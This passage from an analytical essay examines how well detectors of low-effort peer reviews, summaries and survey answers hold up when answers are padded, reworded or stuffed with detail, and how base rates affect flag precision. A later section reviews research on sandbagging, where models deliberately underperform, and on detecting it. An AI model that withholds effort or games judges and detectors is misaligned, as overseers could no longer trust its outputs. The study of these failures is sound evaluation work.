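The judge's scores rose significantly in all five tests. Its prompt for peer reviews doesn't list readability as a criterion, though one could argue that a clearer review is a better one. A bias toward its own prose can't fully explain the increases, because the judge is GPT-4o and it gave the larger gain on Yelp to Llama's rewording. Yelp reviews may have more writing problems to fix.

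Padding raised scores less with the judge than with the human evaluators. A shift of 0.105 corresponds to a probability of about 0.53 that a padded review outscores an original, compared with 0.64 in the human trial. But Goldberg and colleagues added more than twice as many words, so this difference is not good evidence that the judge is less sensitive to padding.

Xu and colleagues conclude that GEM and GEM-S show no significant score increase, which is true of their main setup. On ICLR, however, both scores fell significantly in all three tests. The fall after padding must be an estimation error. A padded review still contains the whole original, which anyone could recover by deleting the filler, so its mutual information with another review is unchanged. Yet GEM-S fell by 0.070 after padding, about a third of the 0.206 it fell when half the sentences were deleted and refilled.

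Rewording by Llama lowered GEM-S by 0.114, more than half as much as replacing every other sentence with padding did. Llama may have dropped some of the reviewers' points, in which case part of the fall is correct. Counting the points before and after rewording would show whether it did. Either way, careful reviewers who write in a second language and have a model polish their text could see their scores fall by a similar amount.

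GEM no longer resists inflation when Llama does the rewriting. Its score rose by 0.138 after padding, slightly more than the judge's did. The scores also rose when Llama had reworded the review and fell when GPT-4o had. A rewriting model may pick out more points from prose in its own family's style, and GPT-4o shows a weaker form of this tendency. Xu and colleagues expect more advanced rewriting models to make GEM more resistant. That's plausible, but the published robustness may not hold after a builder swaps one model in the pipeline.

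### Who gets the change

All these tests compare a review with an altered version of itself, so they measure only how much the alteration inflates its score. The practical danger is greater when only some reviewers make the change. Those who skipped the work have the most reason to dress up their reviews, while careful reviewers may well submit theirs unchanged.

Rewording could make refilled reviews harder for the judge to detect. On Yelp, the judge separated originals from refilled reviews with a d of 0.466, and rewording by Llama raised scores by 0.453 on the same scale. If all reviews were reworded and gained equally, the AUC would stay at 0.63. If only the refilled reviews were reworded, d would fall to 0.013 and the AUC to 0.50. On ICLR, rewording only the refilled reviews with GPT-4o would reduce d from 0.417 to 0.230 and the AUC from 0.62 to 0.56. These projections assume that a refilled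 review gains as much from rewording as an intact one, but it may gain less because GPT-4o already wrote up to half of its sentences.

Polishing can also do harm by lowering a review's GEM-S score. If only careful reviewers had Llama polish their reviews, the d of GEM-S on refilled reviews would fall from 0.206 to 0.092.

Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ExpertGenQA*, had GPT-4o reword machine-written FAQ-style questions about US railway regulations to sound more human, but left the experts' questions unchanged. Nemotron-70B, a reward model, scored the reworded questions much higher than the original versions, and higher than the experts' questions. A second reward model and GPT-4o as a judge showed a similar bias.

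Shahgir and colleagues also measured the questions' usefulness without relying on anyone's taste. They trained a separate small search model on the questions from each of three generation methods, then tested how often it ranked the right passage first. The results ranged from 27.6% to 37.0%, and the reward models' scores did not follow these differences. This supports the view that the scores reflected style, but it is indirect evidence about low-effort detection because reward models usually score answers rather than questions, and the search models were trained on the questions before they were reworded.

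Ma and colleagues found that accuracy held steady after paraphrasing, which is consistent with this because they paraphrased both the good and the bad answers. Any bonus for smoother prose therefore largely cancelled out. A reward model can stay accurate in that test and still fail when only the bad answers are polished.

A builder should therefore alter the good and bad answers separately and report the AUC for four cases:

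- nobody makes the change;
- everybody makes it;
- only the low-effort authors make it;
- only the careful authors make it.

Testing a detector that scores each answer on its own requires only two scores per answer, one before and one after the surface change. A score based on pairs, such as TVD-MI or a judge's win rate, also requires comparing altered answers with unaltered ones, which takes more computation.

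### Four transformations of Reddit summaries

Robertson and Koyejo did measure discrimination after surface changes, using GPT-4o-mini's summaries of 200 Reddit stories. They made four changes:

- Case flipping switches between upper and lower case at every fifth character.
- Format standardisation removes border markup and inserts tags containing a six-character code.
- Padding appends a fixed run of the letter X.
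- Pattern injection inserts three-character codes at regular intervals.

The table gives AUCs for pairs of summaries, computed as for the ICLR reviews. The judge's figures use each summary's win rate against all the others, which gives the judge an advantage over scores based on a single pair. In the summary tasks, ten of the fifteen problematic conditions distort the story on purpose and five are low-effort, so the figures mostly reflect how well distortion is detected.

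| Change | TVD-MI | Mutual information from token probabilities | GPPM | Judge with the source | Judge without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.772 | 0.689 | 0.638 | 0.655 | – |
| Case flipping | 0.707 | 0.618 | 0.562 | 0.598 | 0.456 |
| Format | 0.745 | 0.582 | 0.575 | 0.667 | 0.498 |
| Padding | 0.759 | 0.614 | 0.602 | 0.649 | 0.505 |
| Pattern injection | 0.714 | 0.552 | 0.606 | 0.536 | 0.500 |

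TVD-MI has the highest AUC in every row, and it never falls below 0.70. Robertson and Koyejo overstate the contrast when they conclude that TVD-MI keeps working under attacks that reduce LLM judges to chance. The judge with the source comes close to chance only after pattern injection, and it does slightly better after the format change. Averaged over the four changes, TVD-MI loses 0.041 of AUC and this judge loses 0.043, so TVD-MI's advantage is mostly its higher starting AUC. The judge without the source does end up at chance, but it was already close to chance on unaltered Reddit summaries, where its d was only 0.05, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

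Robertson and Koyejo also read the results as support for their theory, which implies that bounded measures such as TVD-MI should hold up better than unbounded ones. TVD-MI's AUC did fall less than that of the mutual-information score, which fell by 0.098 on average. The results for GPPM, which is also unbounded, fit the theory less clearly. Its AUC fell by 0.052, but its d between good-faith and problematic authors fell by only 0.189, compared with 1.483 for TVD-MI.

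TVD-MI remained much better than the judge with the source at separating the summaries, even though its average score rose after each of the four changes, by between 0.029 and 0.113. None of the changes raised the judge's average score, and pattern injection lowered it by 0.338. A test for inflation alone would therefore fail TVD-MI and pass the judge.

The inserted codes may explain part of TVD-MI's rise. Robertson and Koyejo describe them as derived from the context. If that means the original story, all summaries of one story carry the same code, and the critic can match them by the code alone. Faithful and careless summaries would then match equally well, which would raise the scores and lower the AUC. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because a code computed from the story adds information that wasn't in the answer. The codes can't explain the rise of 0.070 after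 case flipping, which inserts nothing.

It isn't entirely clear whether every summary was altered. Robertson and Koyejo call the changes "shared-pattern manipulations", which suggests that all of them were, and the rise in TVD-MI fits that reading. The judge's scores are harder to reconcile with it. If the judge compares altered summaries only with each other, every win is another summary's loss, so the average win rate has to stay at 0.5 unless the judge declares ties that count for neither side. But when the judge didn't have the source, the average win rate fell by 0.479 after pattern injection. Either the judge called nearly every comparison a tie, or it compared altered summaries with unaltered ones and preferred the unaltered ones.

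If every summary did get the change, none gained a length advantage, so the padding row reveals little about whether padding raises scores. A row of X's also hardly looks like extra work. For the same reasons, the judge's nearly unchanged AUC after padding (0.655 to 0.649) can't show that the instruction in its prompt not to let length influence its evaluation worked. The judge that Xu and colleagues used had no such instruction when its scores rose by 0.105. Adding the instruction to that prompt and scoring the same padded reviews again would test its effect directly, preferably with a current model, since all the judges here date from 2024.

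### Stuffing an answer with detail

A more worrying strategy is to pack an answer with detail from the source, useful or not, to raise its overlap with other answers. The data processing inequality doesn't cover this strategy, and Robertson and Koyejo did not test it. They point out that TVD-MI's upper limit caps how much it can inflate a score but doesn't stop a packed answer from outscoring a better one.

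This strategy looks promising because the critic's prompt puts shared details, facts or entities first among the things the critic should consider. A careless author could have a language model list every name, date and number in a news story, which takes seconds and no judgment about what matters.

The scores for news summaries also suggest that TVD-MI rewards shared detail more than usefulness. GPT-4o-mini's faithful summaries averaged 0.702, while the much shorter summaries by human writers averaged 0.636. Summaries with invented hints of a conspiracy averaged 0.623, close to the human average, presumably because they kept most of the story's facts. This evidence is suggestive at best, because machine authorship could account for some of the gap between the faithful and human summaries.

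GEM is probably less exposed to this version of the strategy. Its rewriting step reduces a review to short judgments and removes specifics such as topics, methods and findings, so a list of dataset names would mostly disappear. The equivalent for GEM would be a long list of stock judgments, such as that the reviewer appreciates the clear writing, criticizes the limited experiments and questions the choice of baselines. If the list is the same for every paper, it adds no mutual information, but a language model's estimate of mutual information could still rise because some item will resemble almost anything another reviewer wrote.

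Both versions are easy to test. The builder adds the details or the stock judgments to only the low-effort answers and recomputes the AUC. For summaries, someone should also read a sample of the edited answers, because adding facts sometimes makes a summary better.

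## Testing on low effort that nobody staged

A detector can pass all the checks so far and still fail in use, because researchers arranged every bad answer in those checks. The last check uses answers whose writers were careless without being asked to be. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of detectors for false statements in AI output, sorts test data into three types that also apply to low effort. Natural data are outputs from ordinary use. Semi-natural data contain genuine failures, but researchers chose the conditions to make failure likely. Synthetic data contain errors that researchers created, as in the halved reviews. *Mycelium* warns that performance on synthetic errors doesn't necessarily transfer to natural ones.

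### The procedure

The builder first holds out a whole degradation method. She might tune the detector on truncated and halved reviews, test it on reviews written from the abstract alone, and then repeat this with each of the other methods held out. A random split isn't enough, because each method leaves the same marks on the tuning and test answers. The GPT-4o judge that Xu and colleagues tested, for instance, did well on halved reviews but failed on reviews written from the abstract.

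Holding out only the model that makes the bad answers is a weaker test. *HalluPeer* (2026) trains detectors on real peer reviews into which a language model has inserted factual errors. It scores them by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are bad) and recall (the share of bad answers that are flagged). When two other models inserted the errors, F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average. The detectors apparently don't depend on one model's habits, but all three models used the same method to insert errors.

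Next, the builder draws a random sample of real answers and has people grade them. The graders need whatever the original writer had, such as the full paper. They shouldn't see the detector's scores, and they should grade how informative an answer is separately from how well it reads. They also have to grade answers the detector did not flag, because flagged answers can show how many flags are right but not how many errors the detector missed. *HalluPeer* ran a detector on 13,803 real reviews and inspected 200 of the flagged ones. To measure missed errors, it annotated a separate set of 1,161 reviews, which contained only 20 genuine errors.

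Natural low effort is also rare, so the last step, reporting accuracy within length bands, requires many graded answers. If 5% of answers are low-effort, 1,000 graded answers contain about 50 of them, and a measured sensitivity of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 11 percentage points either way. Five length bands would have about ten low-effort answers each, which is too few. Two or three bands are more realistic, unless the builder can grade extra answers from the sparse bands.

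### Staged and real deficient reviews

*ReviewGuard* offers the most direct comparison. Its real reviews come from 6,634 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with conflicting scores, and GPT-4.1 labelled 13.1% of the 24,657 reviews deficient. *ReviewGuard* then trained five models on real and synthetic reviews together. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on sufficient reviews and its accuracy on deficient ones. Random guessing would score 0.5, however rare deficient reviews are.

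| Model | Tested on real and synthetic reviews | Tested on real reviews only |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| SciBERT | 0.96 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.79 | 0.67 |

Learning to flag synthetic reviews as deficient is a shortcut that could explain much of the drop. The synthetic data contain six deficient reviews and one sufficient review per paper. If the mixed test set has the same proportions as the whole collection, 92% of its deficient reviews are synthetic, compared with 24% of its sufficient ones. A detector that flagged every synthetic review and no real one would have a balanced accuracy of 0.84 on the mixed test set and 0.5 on real reviews.

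Deficient reviews also seem inherently easier to detect when they are synthetic. When the same five models were trained only on real reviews, four had higher balanced accuracy on synthetic reviews than on real ones (0.76 versus 0.61 for SciBERT), and RoBERTa was at chance on both. *ReviewGuard* concludes instead that these detectors perform poorly on synthetic reviews, because their F1 was lower on them. But F1 depends on how common deficient reviews are, and they make up 13% of the real data and 86% of the synthetic data.

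A word count might do about as well on the real reviews as most of the trained models. Sufficient reviews average 425 words and deficient ones 318, and the Spearman correlation between word count and the label is 0.181. For a label that applies to a share p of the reviews, and a cue with few ties,

ρ = √(12p(1 − p)) × (AUC − 0.5).

The AUC of the word count is therefore about 0.65. Under the usual assumption of normal scores with equal spread, the best cut-off would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.61. By the same calculation, the reviewer's rating of the paper alone would reach about 0.65. The trained models might do better with a different cut-off, so this doesn't prove that they are no better than counting words. But a paper that reports a detector of careless reviews should show that it beats a word count.

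The labels limit conclusions about effort. "Deficient" covers harsh and uninformed reviews as well as superficial ones, and GPT-4.1 may itself have treated short reviews as deficient. Two evaluators checked samples of 100 reviews, and agreement was good on the second sample (Cohen's kappa of 0.88).

*TADDLE* (Duan and Li, 2026) studies reviews that language models wrote under nine personas, three competent and six with a specific fault, such as overlooking evidence in the paper. Eighteen people with reviewing experience at top conferences graded the reviews. The main test set contains 90 reviews by DeepSeek V3.2, a model from 2025, and 60 of them come from faulty personas. The experts judged only 28 of the 90 deficient, so they found at least 32 of the 60 reviews from faulty personas acceptable. Labeling reviews by persona would therefore have mislabeled more than half of those 60.

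Duan and Li also retrained four classifiers from RottenReviews, an earlier system that predicts review quality from countable features. Their accuracy and recall on these reviews imply a balanced accuracy between 0.41 and 0.50, which is no better than chance. On reviews by another model, Llama 3.3 70B, two of the four flagged competent personas slightly more often than faulty ones. Duan and Li suspect that these classifiers had learned to recognise the model that wrote the reviews.

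Their own detector, which checks the review's claims against the paper with several tools, was right on 90% of the test reviews and found 75% of the deficient ones. That is encouraging, but the detector still relies partly on surface cues. Removing the tool that looks for bias and hostile tone reduced F1 by 0.14, more than removing the fact-checking tool (0.08). One of the personas had instructions to be hostile, which probably made the tone tool more useful. With only 28 deficient reviews in the test, differences of this size are rather uncertain.

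A test can look realistic to people and still be too easy. Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. Researchers who compared the edited passages generally judged that the model's edits followed the guidelines better than human ones. Yet language models scored lower on the human versions, and the models ranked differently on the two versions. If the same is true of tests that stage low effort, they could lead a builder to overrate a detector and to choose the wrong one.

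### Is length an artifact?

Someone who hasn't read a paper has little to say about it, and writing takes time, so a short answer is evidence of low effort as long as people write their own answers and gain nothing from writing more. Under those conditions, length is a legitimate cue for a detector, and a test that removes differences in length understates how useful the detector is.

The instructor-graded reviews of student projects support this view. The judge whose scores rose after padding had the highest correlation with the grades, at 0.537, compared with 0.479 for GEM-S. BARTScore precision, which appears to fall with every extra word, had a correlation of −0.511. With its sign reversed, a measure that probably tracks length more than anything else would beat GEM-S too. (With fewer than 200 reviews, none of these differences is secure.)

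The instructor may have rewarded length, as the evaluators in the trial by Goldberg and colleagues did. So agreement between grades and length doesn't show that the longer student reviews were more informative, although many probably were.

The stronger objection is that once reviewers know a conference flags reviews under 200 words, careless ones will write 220. A language model makes even that small effort unnecessary. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, point out that longer texts cost the user of a language model practically nothing extra, while some survey platforms pay more for them. Duan and Li describe the same change in peer review, where a human who skipped the paper usually writes something short, evasive or generic, while a language model that misread it writes something long, orderly and confident.

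Whether length is a shortcut therefore depends on who writes the answers. In a class where students write by hand, a teacher can reasonably use length, but she should check whether the detector does better than a simple word count. She can do this by measuring the detector's accuracy within length bands. If the AUC is about 0.5 in every band, the detector adds nothing to the word count. Where language models may have written the answers, only the accuracy within bands is likely to last.

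### Careless and AI-assisted survey answers

Open-ended survey questions attract low-effort answers because respondents are often paid the same whatever they write. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, cite a study in which 34% of participants on a large crowdsourcing platform reported using language models for such questions. They took three surveys from before 2020, when respondents almost certainly wrote their own answers, and produced AI-assisted counterparts. A model reworded the respondent's own answer, wrote an answer from the question alone, or completed the whole survey while imitating a particular respondent.

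Wang and colleagues tested six existing detectors of machine-written text. The best ones reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.93 on AI answers written from the question alone, but most AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.65 on answers that imitated respondents. The AI answers written from the question alone were about twice as long as the human ones, so a detector that had learned from truncated answers to treat short answers as careless would rate these AI answers above the human ones.

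Looking at all of a respondent's answers together worked better than scoring them one at a time. In a survey of PhD students, a human respondent's shortest answer was typically two words, while an imitation's was six. Relative to their average, the lengths of human answers also varied about twice as much. In a survey on mental health, the imitations filled in ten text fields where humans filled in two. Wang and colleagues combined these cues with a measure of how closely answers match their questions, using five known human respondents for comparison. This detector's average AUC on imitated respondents was 0.75, compared with 0.61 for the best existing detector. It was 0.66 when the imitating model had instructions about both length and skipping questions, so these cues are also easy to weaken.

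AI use and low effort overlap but aren't the same. Someone who writes a thoughtful answer and has a model polish it has put in effort. Every human answer in these data also counts as genuine, even a careless two-word reply. The experiment therefore tests for one way of avoiding work, which the researchers staged.

Lebrun and colleagues tried to remove length as a cue. They took ten human explanations from an earlier survey, had ChatGPT write a counterpart to each at about the same length, and used a second tool to reword ChatGPT's versions. The human texts averaged 57.7 words and the final AI texts 71.2. The difference isn't statistically significant, though ten texts per group is very few. Forty-two students first rated the quality of all 20 texts without knowing that an AI had written any of them, then guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one and were right 76% of the time.

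The human and AI explanations were roughly matched in length but not in readability. On the Flesch scale, where a higher score means easier text, the human explanations averaged 80.1 and the AI ones 39.2, with standard deviations of 10.4 and 13.5. If the scores are roughly normal, the Flesch score alone separates the two groups with an AUC of about 0.99, so a baseline using only surface cues would probably have beaten the students. But readability did not significantly predict the quality ratings. The students may have rated quality on other grounds, though 20 texts are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

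The way Lebrun and colleagues matched length also limits the result. They used the ten longest of 401 human answers, although the average answer was under 21 words. This left out nearly all the respondents who might have been careless.

### Requests that language models leave unfinished

Language models also leave out parts of a task without being told to. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and a DeepSeek reasoning model prompts that spell out what a full answer should contain. Asked for eight challenges in aligning AI with human values, GPT-4o gave five. It also missed two of the five topics in a question on quantum mechanics. Asked for a 1,000-word essay, GPT-4o wrote 326 words and the DeepSeek model wrote 130. With an extra instruction to be exhaustive and a slightly higher temperature, the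 essays grew to 988 and 712 words.

The experiment has only three prompts, the models are old, and a short essay may reflect a trained preference for brevity. The design is still useful because the request specifies what the answer should contain. Anyone can count whether an answer has five items or eight, so the label doesn't depend on a judge's taste. In *Mycelium*'s terms, such answers are roughly semi-natural, since the failures are genuine but the prompts are chosen to provoke them.

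Automatic scoring can overrate incomplete answers. Ma and Liu measured coverage by looking for expected concepts in the answer, with some allowance for paraphrase, and the answer with five of the eight items scored 0.90 out of 1. Asking for more detail also doesn't always produce a longer answer. The extra instruction slightly shortened GPT-4o's answer to that prompt, from 299 words to 269.

A builder could easily extend this design by sending a current model several hundred requests that each list the required parts. She would then count the parts missing from each answer and compare complete and incomplete answers of similar length. A low-effort answer can also cover every part superficially, so people would still have to grade a sample for depth.

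### Models that hold back on purpose

Low effort is harder to detect in capable AI systems, because a model that withholds effort may still write a long, fluent and well-formatted answer, which an LLM judge may even prefer.

Most research on deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, uses test questions with known answers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies a statistical model from educational testing that relates each right or wrong answer to the question's difficulty and the test-taker's ability. One check looks for implausible patterns of right and wrong answers, and another compares a model's current ability with its past ability. Together they detected 94–97% of runs in which researchers had told a model to underperform. Both checks use only whether answers are right or wrong, so length and style can't distort their results. They need an answer key, which a peer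 review doesn't have, and a record of earlier performance.

Instructing a model to underperform can itself produce patterns in the model's answers. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), the small model Llama-3-8B followed such an instruction by favouring certain answer positions. A detector trained on its answers could learn this position preference, which a model that underperforms for other reasons might not have. According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), detection from a model's outputs alone is not robust, and methods that read its internal activations do better but are imperfect.

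Neither paper shows whether a detector can recognise withheld effort in free text of equal length and style, and no published test of that seems to exist. One could have a model do the same task twice, once in full and once leaving out part of the investigation, then match the answers for length and format. Experts in the task would count the omissions. The incomplete answers would still be staged, but the test would be closer to the case that matters to overseers.

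### What a flag is worth when low effort is rare

Suppose 5% of answers are low-effort. On ordinary degraded answers, a detector flags 80% of the bad answers (its sensitivity) and leaves 80% of the good ones alone (its specificity). After the builder matches length and style, both figures fall to 60%. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

| | 80% and 80% | 60% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Low-effort answers flagged | 40 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
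| Good answers flagged | 190 of 950 | 380 of 950 |
| Precision | 17.4% | 7.3% |
| Flagged answers to read per low-effort answer found | about 6 | about 14 |

In a test with equal numbers of good and bad answers, the precision would be 80% before matching and 60% after. At a base rate of 5%, more than four in five flags would be wrong even with the better detector. After matching, checking every flagged answer is only slightly better than picking answers at random, which takes 20 answers on average to find a low-effort one.

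The drop in the example is larger than the GPT-4o judge's measured drop, but the end point is similar. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, and the cut-off makes sensitivity and specificity equal, the judge's results correspond to a sensitivity and specificity of 74% on halved reviews and 58% on refilled ones.

*HalluPeer* reports a test on natural errors, though these were factual errors rather than low effort. A detector trained only on inserted errors found all 20 natural ones among the 1,161 annotated reviews, but it also flagged 22.1% of the reviews without an error. That is about 252 false alarms, so roughly 7% of the flags were right. If half of the reviews had contained errors, the same rates would have made 82% of the flags right. The detector transferred well to natural errors, as far as 20 examples can show, but its flags would be a poor basis for a complaint about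 a reviewer.

A stricter threshold raises precision but catches fewer cases. The combined survey detector of Wang and colleagues finds 27.7% of imitated respondents when it wrongly flags 5% of humans, and 15.5% when it wrongly flags 1%. If 5% of respondents were imitations, its precision would be 23% at the looser setting and 45% at the stricter one. If 34% were, its precision would be 74% and 89%. A builder who doesn't know the rate of low effort in her data can't tell how precise her flags are, so she should estimate that rate from the graded random sample before she acts on any flag.
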